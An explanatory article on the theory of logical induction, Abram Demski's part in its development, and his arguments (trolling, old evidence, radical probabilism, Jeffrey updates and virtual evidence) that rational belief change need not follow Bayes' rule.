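# Abram Demski on logical induction and what it means for rational belief

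## What is logical induction, and what was Demski's part in it?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, such as that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published it in 2016. Abram Demski had worked on the problem with Garrabrant for about two years before the breakthrough, but was not a co-author. He has since argued that the result bears on rational belief in general. On the standard account, a person who learns E for certain should make a Bayesian update, replacing the probability of every statement with its earlier probability given E. Demski's main claim is that rational changes of belief need not take this form.

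The definition of pi fixes every one of its digits, and anyone with enough computing time could work out any of them. For a digit far enough along, nobody has that much time, so a sensible person who has to bet on it will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. As Yuan (2016) pointed out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, people do this without any proof that the digits of pi are evenly spread. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic already fixes but which the reasoner has not worked out. Unlike uncertainty about a hidden coin, uncertainty about the digit would eventually go away with enough thinking.

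Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the 10%. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, 1+1=2 implies it, because anything implies a logical truth, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and the claim gets probability zero. Probability theory in this form assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Philosophers noticed the problem decades ago, and some proposed suspending the law until somebody proves the implication, but that doesn't settle what the probability should be in the meantime.

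### The criterion

Logical induction starts from an old argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that an agent whose odds break them is open to a Dutch book. But a bookie who knows a single logical fact that the agent does not can also build one, so only an omniscient agent is safe from every bookie. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but restrict which bookies the agent must be safe from.

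"Logical Induction" attaches a share to each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents on day n means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50% that day.

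A deductive process runs alongside the market and reveals proved sentences day by day. In the paper's standard example, it releases on day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should give sentences sensible prices well before the process reaches them.

Traders now take the place of the bookies. A trader is a betting strategy that uses the prices up to and including today's to place orders to buy and sell. It has to work out its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, so its computing time may grow like n² or n¹⁰ but not like 2ⁿ. The strategy can require almost no mathematics. One trader in the paper compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper and sells the other, without assessing whether the sentence is true. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter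 version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe the polynomial limit as not crucial to the definition. A tighter limit on the traders gives a weaker reasoner that runs faster.

Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled, so defining when it beats the market takes some care. Each day, the trader's cash and shares are valued under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with what the deductive process has published so far. The assignments only have to respect "and", "or" and "not", because a deeper consistency check would bring back omniscience. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these assignments, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

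Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks at most 50 cents a day. After that, it makes a sure 50 cents every day without end, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and a trader pays $5 for ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", every remaining truth assignment makes at least one of A and B true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

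The same reasoning gives the 10% for pi. If the price of "this digit is a 7" kept falling to 8 cents for later and later digits, a trader could buy each time. About one share in ten would pay out, so the trader would get back 10 cents on average for every 8 it spent. It could keep its losses bounded by holding only a small stake in unsettled digits at any moment. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep making this mistake. The theorem behind this example requires the digits to look random to every method such traders could use, including methods that read the market's own prices. The paper assumes this about the late digits of pi but does not prove it.

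### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that for every deductive process there is a computable market that meets this standard. This is not obvious, since there are infinitely many traders and each one sees the prices before it bets. Their construction has three parts.

The first gives any trader a budget of b dollars by scaling down its orders so that it can never lose more than b under any assignment not yet ruled out. A trader that would never have reached that limit trades exactly as before.

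The second merges all the traders into one, called a trading firm. A program lists every polynomial-time trader. The firm runs the kth trader from day k onwards, once for each whole-dollar budget b, and divides its orders by 2^(k+b). This scaling limits the firm's total loss from all the losing traders to $2. So if even one trader can win without limit, the firm can too, but more slowly.

The third part uses the trades the firm is about to make to set the day's prices. Suppose we raise the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot make money. The exact prices may not be fractions that a computer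 can write down, so the algorithm searches by brute force for nearby prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 over all days. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and hence no trader does.

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous functions, so the size of a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. This restriction matters most for sentences about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which the market could settle. Because the trader has to switch gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

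### What it guarantees

The authors designed the algorithm to satisfy only two requirements, that it be computable and that no efficient trader exploit it. They then proved that formal versions of ten others, most of them long discussed in the literature, follow. This is their best argument that the criterion captures something about good reasoning and is not just a rule about markets. The main guarantees are these:

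- The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability in full.
- If a polynomial-time program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. (The authors compare G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.)
- If the axioms imply that exactly one sentence in each of a series of groups is true, and a polynomial-time program can list the groups, the prices in the nth group on day n come to add up to $1, even when the market cannot yet tell which sentence it is.
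- A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- When a program never halts, the market learns not to expect it to halt within any computable time, even if the axioms cannot prove that it runs for ever.
- The market comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current prices. For a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 80 cents", the price tends to 80 cents.
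- The prices are well calibrated, in a qualified sense, and they come to defer to the market's own later prices.

These guarantees all hold in the limit, with no bound on how long they take. One of the paper's theorems shows that a logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to zero on day 23, because traders can make only a finite amount of money from one day of bad prices. A market can therefore satisfy the criterion and still assign absurd probabilities this week, but it cannot forever repeat a mistake that an efficient trader could profit from.

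Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory as strong as arithmetic, no computable function gives the day after which the price of each theorem stays within a chosen distance of $1. Such a function would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable. The program would search for a proof while checking the price, and if the price was too low after the given day, it could conclude that no proof exists. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this in general.

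The paper gives no figure for the algorithm's running time. The authors call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and searches through possible prices, and elsewhere they use the word "abysmal". Users also cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on a single conjecture. The authors do not offer it for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can run but that has helped people think about methods computers can run.

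### Demski's part

Demski published on the problem before Garrabrant did. His "Logical Prior Probability" (2012) set out a way to assign probabilities to sentences of logic, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that they use its framework. They also say it contains the first formal statement they know of for one of their requirements, that a reasoner should give some positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. This is harder than it sounds because the usual axioms of set theory are infinite in number, and a reasoner that gave each an independent 50% probability would give all of them together a probability of zero. Demski's method, like logical induction, is computable and obeys the laws of probability in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say the main thing logical induction adds is that it gives sensible probabilities long before proofs are found.

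In 2013 Demski and Will Sawin also proved that a computable method that avoids unfounded certainty and is even weakly coherent cannot also become certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" as it sees more instances. Logical inductors do not become certain of every such statement.

Garrabrant tells the rest from memory in his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, and admits to some gaps. In December 2013 he described his own proposal to Demski, whom he knew only from a local meet-up of readers of Less Wrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI. Demski answered that it was either wrong or equivalent to his own. "He was right and his proposal was better", Garrabrant writes. They began working together, and in April 2014 they started the first MIRIx, a local group for research on MIRI's problems. They gave up Garrabrant's proposal when they saw that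 a single logical observation could drastically lower a probability that it should not have lowered.

In August 2014 they visited MIRI, where they discussed the probability that a very late digit is 0. This discussion led to a new goal, the Benford test, which an algorithm passes if it finds the right frequency for sentences that look random to any fast method. (The test is named after Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1.) The group failed at it for months, until Garrabrant found an ugly solution in March 2015. He then set out to find a single algorithm that handled seemingly random sentences, as his did, and became coherent in the limit, as Demski's did.

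Garrabrant had the key idea in February 2016, while walking to work. He noticed that both properties were special cases of a single one: no gambler who starts with finite wealth and sees the probabilities each day can win without limit. He told Demski and the MIRI office. Taylor was the first to point out that continuity would make the prices solvable, and she and Garrabrant had the core of the proof the same day. The next six months went mostly into tidying the theory.

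On this account, Demski developed an important forerunner of logical induction and collaborated on much of the early work, but he did not contribute the betting criterion or the proof. He co-wrote two of the group's 2016 papers that led up to the result, and the five authors thank him in the final paper.

Demski makes his own case in *Implications of Logical Induction*, a sequence of twelve posts. He aims to explain the theory and make its consequences intuitive. He also aims to "question basic probabilistic and decision-theoretic principles in light of logical induction", which he labels as more speculative.

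## Why does Demski think mathematical belief needs a market rather than Bayes' rule?

Demski first tried to make Bayes' rule work for mathematics. In the spring of 2016, some months before the logical induction paper came out, he was designing a reasoner that makes an ordinary Bayesian update on each new proof. Such a reasoner responds to a proof in the way its earlier self would have chosen, so it has no incentive to rewrite its own rules. But in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), he showed that someone who picks which theorems the reasoner sees, and in what order, can push its beliefs up and down forever without showing it anything false.

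### How to troll a mathematician

Suppose the reasoner gives probability 1/2 to a sentence A that nobody has proved or refuted. The troll, as Demski calls the person choosing the theorems, looks for a sentence B such that "A implies B" is provable and the reasoner's probability for B given A is at most 1/2. If it is exactly 1/2, the reasoner assigns 1/4 to A with B, 1/4 to A without B, and 1/2 to not-A. A proof that A implies B rules out A without B. This leaves A half as likely as not-A, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If B's probability given A was below 1/2, A's probability falls further.

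The troll can then find another such sentence and halve the odds again, which brings the probability of A down to 1/5 or less. After ten theorems it is below one in a thousand. To push A back up, the troll does the same to not-A. If C had at most an even chance given not-A, a proof that not-A implies C removes at least half the probability of not-A and so at least doubles the odds on A. The troll can go on forever as long as A stays undecided and the reasoner has not become certain about it.

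A single step of this kind can be reasonable. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox. If we accept the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, we can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may sensibly trust the axiom less. But the troll picks a B that is itself a theorem, which makes "A implies B" provable whatever A is about. Suppose the reasoner considers A and B unrelated and gives each 1/2. A proof of B would leave A at 1/2. The troll instead withholds that proof and shows only the implication, so the reasoner drops A to 1/3. A would return to 1/2 if the reasoner later saw B proved as well.

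A suitable B always exists if a computer can calculate the reasoner's probabilities. Suppose there were none. Every provable sentence would then have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is provable. A program could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by calculating whether each sentence's probability given A was above 1/2.

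No program that always gives an answer can answer "yes" to every sentence arithmetic proves and "no" to every sentence it refutes. If such a program existed, we could write a sentence D that is true exactly when the program answers "no" about D. If the program answered "yes", arithmetic would refute D, and if it answered "no", arithmetic would prove D, so the program would be wrong either way. Demski credits this version of the proof mainly to Garrabrant. The proof also assumes that the reasoner respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem a probability of zero.

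Demski's own reasoner updated on the fact that B has a proof instead of on B itself, and he showed that a slightly more restricted form of the trick works on it too. A troll can mislead the reasoner even about sentences that will eventually be settled, making it almost certain of one just before somebody refutes it.

Demski was less worried about a reasoner meeting an actual troll than about it trolling itself. Its own search for proofs turns up theorems in some order, and he had no guarantee that the order was harmless. Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner should take account of how the theorems were chosen. If we judge the colours in a ball pit from a handful of balls, it matters whether someone picked them at random. Similarly, a reasoner that expected a run of evidence against A could discount that evidence.

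Demski ruled out this approach in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (May 2016). He imagined a troll that works through all the theorems of arithmetic, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and proves that A implies each one. In the plain version of the argument, each proof multiplies the odds on A by the reasoner's probability for the next B, given A and the implications so far. The product of these factors is the probability, given A, that the whole list is true. The odds on A therefore sink to zero unless the reasoner gives a positive probability to all the theorems being true at once, and no computable assignment of probabilities that respects "and", "or" and "not" can do that. The reasoner's belief in A will sink even if it knows the troll's plan and has far more computing power than the troll. A month later, in *Questioning GLS-coherence*, Demski wrote that the trolling theorem cast doubt on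 the assumptions behind his design.

### A Bayesian who resists

Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, later found a Bayesian solution, which Demski wrote up in January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat starts from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn. The reasoner imagines an endless list of true sentences, built by drawing from this distribution one sentence at a time and discarding any that contradicts those already on the list by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. The prior probability of A is the chance that A appears in the list.

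So far this is a simplified form of Demski's 2012 method. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which proofs arrive. If B is the fifth theorem proved, the reasoner updates on "the fifth sentence on the list is B", which contains more information than B alone.

A could still be the next sentence drawn, however many implications the troll has proved, unless something has already settled whether A is true. The probability of A therefore never falls below the chance of drawing A, and by the same reasoning it never rises above one minus the chance of drawing not-A. If both chances are 1%, the troll can only move the probability of A between 1% and 99%.

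One reader objected that this protects very few sentences. The chances of drawing each sentence add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more, and the rest have a lower guaranteed floor. The prior can guarantee any given floor above zero for only finitely many sentences. The reader found this especially unnatural because arithmetic has endless families of similar sentences, and the prior has to favour a few members of each.

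Under Eisenstat's prior, the swings also die out eventually, which partly answers the objection. The reasoner's beliefs converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, even on sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. This happens because some finite set of sentences is so large that the reasoner is almost certain nature will settle A by drawing from the set before it draws an undecidable sentence from outside. Eventually the reasoner has learned every logical relation within the set that the theorems will ever establish. A new theorem linking A to some obscure sentence outside the set then hardly matters, because the reasoner expects nature to settle A before that sentence comes up. But Demski gives no bound on how long this takes, and in the meantime a troll can still do a lot to swing the reasoner's belief in an obscure A.

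The trolling argument therefore rules out only the most obvious way of applying Bayes' rule in mathematics. Eisenstat's reasoner is stable because, however long the troll goes on, it expects the next theorem to come from the same fixed distribution. One commenter called this "a bit cheaty".

Demski still regarded logical induction as the best theory of logical uncertainty. It also resists trolls, because a price that swung forever between 1/3 and 2/3 would let a trader buy low and sell high without limit. He doesn't claim that Eisenstat's prior can anticipate proofs the way a logical inductor does.

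### Credit for being early

Demski made his positive case for the market in February 2018. A reasoner can improve its beliefs by spending another hour checking them for consistency, without observing anything new. Bayes' rule doesn't account for this kind of improvement, because a Bayesian hypothesis is a complete set of probabilities, fixed at the start, and only evidence can change its weight. Demski sees the traders in logical induction as a different kind of hypothesis, a way of changing beliefs as one thinks longer.

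Bayesians score a hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, which works because its predictions were on record beforehand. A hypothesis that can change its predictions along the way is harder to score, because someone could always adjust it to fit afterwards. The market solves this by paying a trader only for moving a price in the right direction before other traders do.

Demski illustrates this with the prime number theorem, which gives the proportion of primes among large numbers. Near a billion, about 1 in 21 numbers is prime. If the market prices each sentence "this number is prime" at 10 cents there, a trader who uses the theorem can profit by selling. Once prices reflect the theorem, the trader can no longer profit from knowing it. If prices have since come to reflect more accurate rules (for instance, that even numbers above 2 are never prime), a trader who pushes every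 price back to 1 in 21 loses money.

This also explains a kind of mathematical progress that is puzzling on the Bayesian view. The Catalan numbers, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on, count the ways of correctly arranging n pairs of brackets. Anyone can compute them by listing the arrangements and counting. Yet mathematicians study such sequences much as scientists study data, looking for patterns and testing guesses, and they greatly value a closed formula, here (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!). The definition of the sequence already gives probability 1 to every term, so the formula cannot fit the data any better. A Bayesian can pretend not to know where the sequence came from and treat the formula as a guess about its source, but Demski replies that this does not explain why a closed formula matters so much.

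On his account, the formula matters because it gives the same answer as listing brackets, but faster. A trader with the formula can find the 20th Catalan number, 6,564,120,420, in a few dozen multiplications and buy the right sentence while another trader is still listing brackets, so only the first trader makes money.

### The trouble with known facts

If only early predictions earn anything, a new theory gets no credit for explaining what everyone already knows. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence and usually raise it against Bayesians. Before general relativity, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explained the extra shift, which seems plainly to count in its favour. But for a Bayesian, a known fact already has probability 1, so updating on it can't make the theory more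 probable.

Demski concedes that the problem of old evidence is in one sense worse for logical induction. A Bayesian can say that an ideal reasoner would have had general relativity among its hypotheses from the start. Someone who thinks of the theory late should therefore calculate the weight it would have had by now, multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives to all the evidence so far. A logical inductor has no such calculation. Shares in the fact about Mercury already cost $1, so nobody can make money by buying them. Demski sees some sense in this, since known facts may have biased the search for the theory, but he thinks ruling out old evidence altogether would be wrong.

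Demski reports a reply from Eisenstat, though he says he may have garbled it. A trader can bet in advance on a method of generating theories. In Demski's words, "You're betting on a particular school of thought, rather than a known hypothesis." For example, a trader might bet that a certain method will eventually produce a theory that fits Mercury's orbit. If it does, the trader can use its winnings to back the theory's new predictions.

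A trader can bet on a method of prediction without being able to run it. No computer can run Solomonoff's method of induction, but the probabilities it would give are well defined, so a trader can bet that they will prove good in hindsight. If such bets do well, the market shifts towards predictions that Solomonoff's method would later support.

The reply favours theories whose predictions anyone can work out. Demski contrasts them with a "Great Master" whose pronouncements always come true but who alone knows what the next one will be. Followers can profit from each pronouncement as it comes. But nobody can calculate what the Master would have predicted about Mercury, so the Master cannot gain credit from old evidence as an explicit theory can.

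Demski calls all this "terribly informal". The market includes every efficient strategy, so it includes traders that bet on methods, but he proves nothing about how much they would earn or how soon. Someone also has to specify the method before anyone proposes the theory, and it is hard to say what that method would have been in Einstein's case.

### Evidence as one more trader

In logical induction as published, traders make predictions and the deductive process supplies the evidence. In 2025 Demski argued that this division is not fundamental. We can think of the deductive process as another trader, one with unlimited money, who buys every proved sentence until its price reaches $1. Unlimited money would normally let a trader distort the market. This one is harmless because it never reverses its position, so it only transfers money from the traders who bet against it to those who bet with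 it.

If evidence is a kind of trading, it can also come in weaker forms. Demski's example is an "Occam trader", which buys sentences in proportion to how simple they are. Some of its purchases are in effect predictions, because many simple sentences will later be proved and the trader will profit. It also buys sentences that will never be settled. Those purchases only move the price in a direction that we have some reason to trust, which is closer to what evidence does.

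Ordinary trades can also serve as both prediction and evidence. If Alice buys a share at 40 cents and later sells it to Bob at 60, Bob's purchase is evidence that Alice was right and also his own bet on the future. Demski calls anything that can play both roles a "judgement". He includes philosophical intuitions, because an intuition can be strong evidence against a theory and still be overruled by other intuitions. He also wants developers to train AI systems along these lines for questions where feedback on the final answer is no more reliable than the arguments for it.

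This proposal has much less mathematics behind it than the original theory. If the deductive process and an Occam trader both had unlimited money, they would sometimes insist on different prices. Demski says that deciding which traders can safely have unlimited money would require a weaker notion of exploitability than the paper's, which he has not worked out. Someone outside the market also has to choose which traders to treat as evidence, and Demski accepts that this choice is partly subjective.

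### Traders and scientific theories

Richard Ngo, who writes on AI safety and the theory of knowledge, argued in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) that giving probabilities to true-or-false statements works only in simple domains, and that we should give degrees of truth to whole models of the world instead. He criticised logical induction in passing for its focus on statements. In *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology*, posted on June 9, 2026, he called that criticism "pretty off-base" and described logical induction as a major step towards a formal account of how science works.

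The traders changed his mind, because they resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses do. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything, and only one hypothesis can be true. A trader can specialise, as scientific theories do. The law of conservation of energy does not give the half-life of tritium, and nobody considers that a flaw. Several traders can also be right at once about different subjects. Most traders have not yet entered the market, just as nobody has yet thought of most theories.

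Ngo thinks scientists give a theory some credit for explaining a known fact, but much less than for predicting a new one. Solomonoff's method can treat the two alike because it penalises complexity. Each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its prior probability, so the penalty for building in known facts cancels the gain from fitting them. Scientists cannot measure complexity that precisely, so they discount explanations made after the fact. Ngo does not see an easy way to build the same discount into a market. A new trader's bets would have changed past prices, so we would apparently have to rerun the whole market to find out how that trader would have done.

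He also doubts that a trader's wealth can represent how true a theory is. If a mostly true theory's money were split among many slightly different versions of it, each would be just as close to the truth but much poorer. Traders also make the most money by betting against the consensus, so a contrarian can end up richer than a conformist who is right more often. Some traders, such as those that only compare prices, have no model of the world at all. A theory can keep most of its reputation after one mistake is corrected, but a corrected trader enters the market as a newcomer. Ngo suggests letting traders give money to one another, but is unsure whether this would add anything important.

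A commenter on the post raised a more basic difficulty. In the paper's construction, traders start with arbitrary budgets, and the proof works for any computable list of traders as long as each gets some budget. The market also never drops a trader that has failed, so it has to keep calculating that trader's orders every day. The commenter thought that a related design, in which hypotheses that go broke stop taking part, fits Ngo's picture better. The difficulty affects Demski's account of credit as well as Ngo's, because the 2016 paper's guarantees are about prices and do not show that a trader's wealth measures how much anyone should believe it.

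## If Bayes' rule is not required, what limits how beliefs may change?

By 2020 Demski thought that few of his readers had understood the main lesson of logical induction, that a rational change of belief need not be a Bayesian update. He explained it again that year in *Radical Probabilism*, leaving out most of the market's technical details and drawing on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who apparently began working out a similar view in the 1950s. Jeffrey's view, which he called radical probabilism, is that a rational change of belief need not come from learning anything with certainty and need not follow a fixed rule.

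Jeffrey arrived at this view by trying to drop every assumption about rational belief that he could not justify, not by thinking about mathematics or limited computing time. He gave no algorithm, and he still required a person's beliefs to obey the laws of probability at every moment, whereas a logical inductor's beliefs do so only in the limit. Demski counts the missing algorithm as an advantage for teaching, since it leaves fewer technical details to explain. But he says he can't imagine caring about Jeffrey's view without logical uncertainty as a motive, and he is amazed that Jeffrey reached it without that motive.

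### A theorem and a rule

Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at the same time:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose that on Monday a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that Tuesday's forecast will predict a wet Saturday (E). She also thinks that if it does, there is an 80% chance that Saturday will be wet (H). The laws of probability then commit her to a 40% chance that E and H are both true. If she bet at any other odds, a bookie could make a Dutch book against her that same day. Neither Jeffrey nor Demski disputes this.

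Under the Bayesian update rule, she should move to 80% on Tuesday if the forecast is wet. The theorem does not imply this, because she could move to 60% instead and still have consistent probabilities on Tuesday.

Jeffrey's name for the view that every rational change of belief is a Bayesian update was "dogmatic probabilism". Demski traces it to three assumptions about change:

- Only observations give a reasoner grounds for changing its beliefs.
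- The reasoner becomes certain of whatever it observes.
- The change is rigid, meaning that an update on E leaves all probabilities conditional on E, and on not-E, as they were.

If the woman becomes certain of E, her new probability for H must equal her new probability for H given E. By rigidity, this equals her old probability for H given E, so she has made a Bayesian update. Radical probabilists drop all three assumptions and require only that the reasoner not be open to a Dutch book.

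### A bookie who knows too much

Bayesians have a Dutch book argument for the updating rule too, which the philosopher David Lewis devised. Suppose the woman has already decided that a wet forecast will move her only to 60%. On Monday a bookie sells her three bets, each at a price she considers fair:

- For $40, a bet that pays $100 if both the forecast and Saturday are wet.
- For $40, a bet that pays $80 if the forecast is dry.
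- For $10, a bet that pays $20 if the forecast is wet.

She has now spent $90. If the forecast is dry, she collects $80. If it is wet, she collects $20 and the bookie buys back the first bet for $60, which she now thinks is a fair price. She loses $10 either way.

But the bookie could choose these bets only because he knew what probability she would move to. If she had moved to 90%, he would have had to pay $90 for the first bet, and she would have finished $20 ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Bas van Fraassen with the point that no betting strategy guarantees a profit unless the agent commits herself beforehand to one particular departure from the rule. In some cases it is enough that she has a definite probability of departing in a specific way, because the bookie can add a side bet on whether she will. He cannot guarantee a profit against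 someone who has no idea how she will react.

Lewis's argument therefore applies to plans. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) likewise treats arguments of this kind as applying first to plans and dispositions and only secondarily to actual behaviour. Brian Skyrms (1993) also stressed that coherence over time is a property of a whole updating strategy, not just of today's beliefs paired with some later ones. Demski concludes that the argument shows only that people who know how they will respond to a particular observation should plan to respond as Bayes' rule requires.

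Demski counts a bookie's profit against his customer only if the bookie knows no more than she does, because a bookie who knows more can take her money however rational she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that test, because beliefs that break the laws of probability are inconsistent even when a bookie would need to know an obscure logical truth to exploit them. It counts the losing bets against her if her own beliefs determine them. The woman who has no plan passes both tests, since nothing she believes on Monday settles what she will believe on Tuesday.

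A computer program is a harder case because, as one reader pointed out to Demski, a bookie with enough computing power could work out the program's future beliefs and bet accordingly. Demski agreed that it makes little sense to assume the bookie doesn't know them when anyone could calculate them from the program's present state. Logical induction instead limits the bookies' computing time.

### Learning without certainty

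We can drop the assumptions one at a time, starting with certainty. In an example of Jeffrey's, which Stephen Yablo discusses in *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026), someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, she thought it was 30% likely to be green, 30% blue and 40% violet. Afterwards her figures are 70%, 25% and 5%. She has clearly learned something, but it is hard to name a proposition she is now certain of that would explain the new figures.

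A Bayesian will answer that she is certain of how the cloth looked. Demski imagines Jeffrey replying that she has no detailed knowledge of the light reaching her eyes, that her retina processes the signals before her brain receives them, and that the optic nerve then adds noise. One reader objected that some message must reach whatever does the updating, and that a reasoner can be certain of having received it. Demski accepted that this is possible, but said the reasoner would then need a model of everything that could have distorted the message on the way. He also conceded that Jeffrey never shows how to design a reasoner without a boundary where such messages arrive.

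Without certainty, the Dutch book argument still supports rigidity for planned changes. There is only one rigid way to move A to a new probability c:

P_new(B) = c × P_old(B|A) + (1 − c) × P_old(B|not A)

This is a Jeffrey update. It averages the Bayesian updates she would have made on learning A and on learning not-A. When c is 1, it is the Bayesian update on A.

Jeffrey updates are awkward because their order matters. Suppose Ann and Bob, who usually go out together, may come to a party. We give 40% to both coming, 40% to neither, and 10% each to Ann alone and Bob alone. A vague hint then raises the probability that Bob will come from 50% to 60%, which also raises Ann's to 56%. If a similar hint then moves Ann's to 60%, that is a rise of only four points, so the second hint has less effect than the first. The probability that Ann comes alone ends at about 8.6%, and that Bob comes alone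 at 10.9%. If we had heard about Ann first, these last two figures would be swapped.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, recommended a different method, and Jeffrey came to favour it too. Instead of deciding where a belief should end up, we decide how strongly the hint supports it. We write E for the hint and say, for instance, that P(E|B) and P(E|not B) stand in the ratio 3:2. We then multiply the probability of every case in which Bob comes by 3 and every other case by 2, and rescale so that they add up to 1. Demski calls this virtual evidence, because E is only a label for the change and not a proposition with a probability of its own. Multiplication gives the same result in any order:

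| | At the start | Jeffrey updates, Bob first | Jeffrey updates, Ann first | Virtual evidence of 3:2 for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both come | 0.400 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.563 |
| Ann alone | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Bob alone | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Neither | 0.400 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.250 |

Virtual evidence helps us combine the opinions of experts whose reasoning we can't follow. In Demski's example, we want to know whether an ancient artefact came from aliens. A metallurgist finds the test results four times as likely if people made it, while an anthropologist finds its style twice as likely if aliens did. Together they favour a human origin by 2:1, so if we started at 3:1 in favour of people, we should now be at 6:1. The calculation requires the two judgements to be independent of each other and of our starting odds. Demski admits that independence is "a bit murky"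 here, because its usual definition applies only to propositions that have probabilities.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Demski next drops the assumption of rigidity. A person may have decided in advance that if a UFO landed in her garden, she would conclude that she was hallucinating. But she may have no plan for seeing a convincing proof of a theorem she expected to be false, and would have to think it over. Demski calls a change that breaks rigidity a fluid update. The only single fluid update that a Dutch book rules out is one that raises a probability from zero.

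Demski imagines a Bayesian objecting that updates must come from somewhere. The Bayesian argues that a brain or a program follows some procedure, and anyone can predict the result of a procedure, so the updates must be rigid. Demski's best reply relies on logical uncertainty. A reasoner can know exactly which procedure it follows and still not know the result until the procedure finishes. For example, it might run a quick test on a large number and become 95% sure that the number is prime, even though it observed nothing new and couldn't have foreseen the 95%. This answers the objection as long as the bookie can't finish the calculation first, so the reply depends on the limit logical induction puts on bookies.

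Yablo argues against rigidity without appealing to logical uncertainty. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and we bet that all three land heads. We then learn that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. Our chance of winning was 1/8, and a Bayesian update divides it by the 3/4 chance of what we learned, which gives 1/6. That is right if someone simply tells us this. But suppose we saw one of the two coins land heads, couldn't tell whose it was, and didn't see the other. The unseen coin and Cleo's each have an even chance of being heads, so our chance of winning is 1/4. Two glimpses of a coin showing heads, possibly the same coin twice, can raise our chance further.

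The obvious Bayesian reply is that we learned more than "Al's or Betty's" and should update on all of it. Yablo sees "nothing definitively wrong" with this, but doubts that anyone has probabilities ready for every way a piece of news might arrive. He proposes averaging over the facts that the experience may have shown us, weighted by how likely it is to have shown each one. In the single-glimpse case, the Bayesian reply looks easy to apply, since updating on "the coin on the left landed heads" also gives 1/4. Yablo's argument is stronger for experiences that nobody could have described beforehand. His rule is also less radical than a fluid update, because it applies Jeffrey's formula to possible meanings of the experience and so is still rigid with respect to those.

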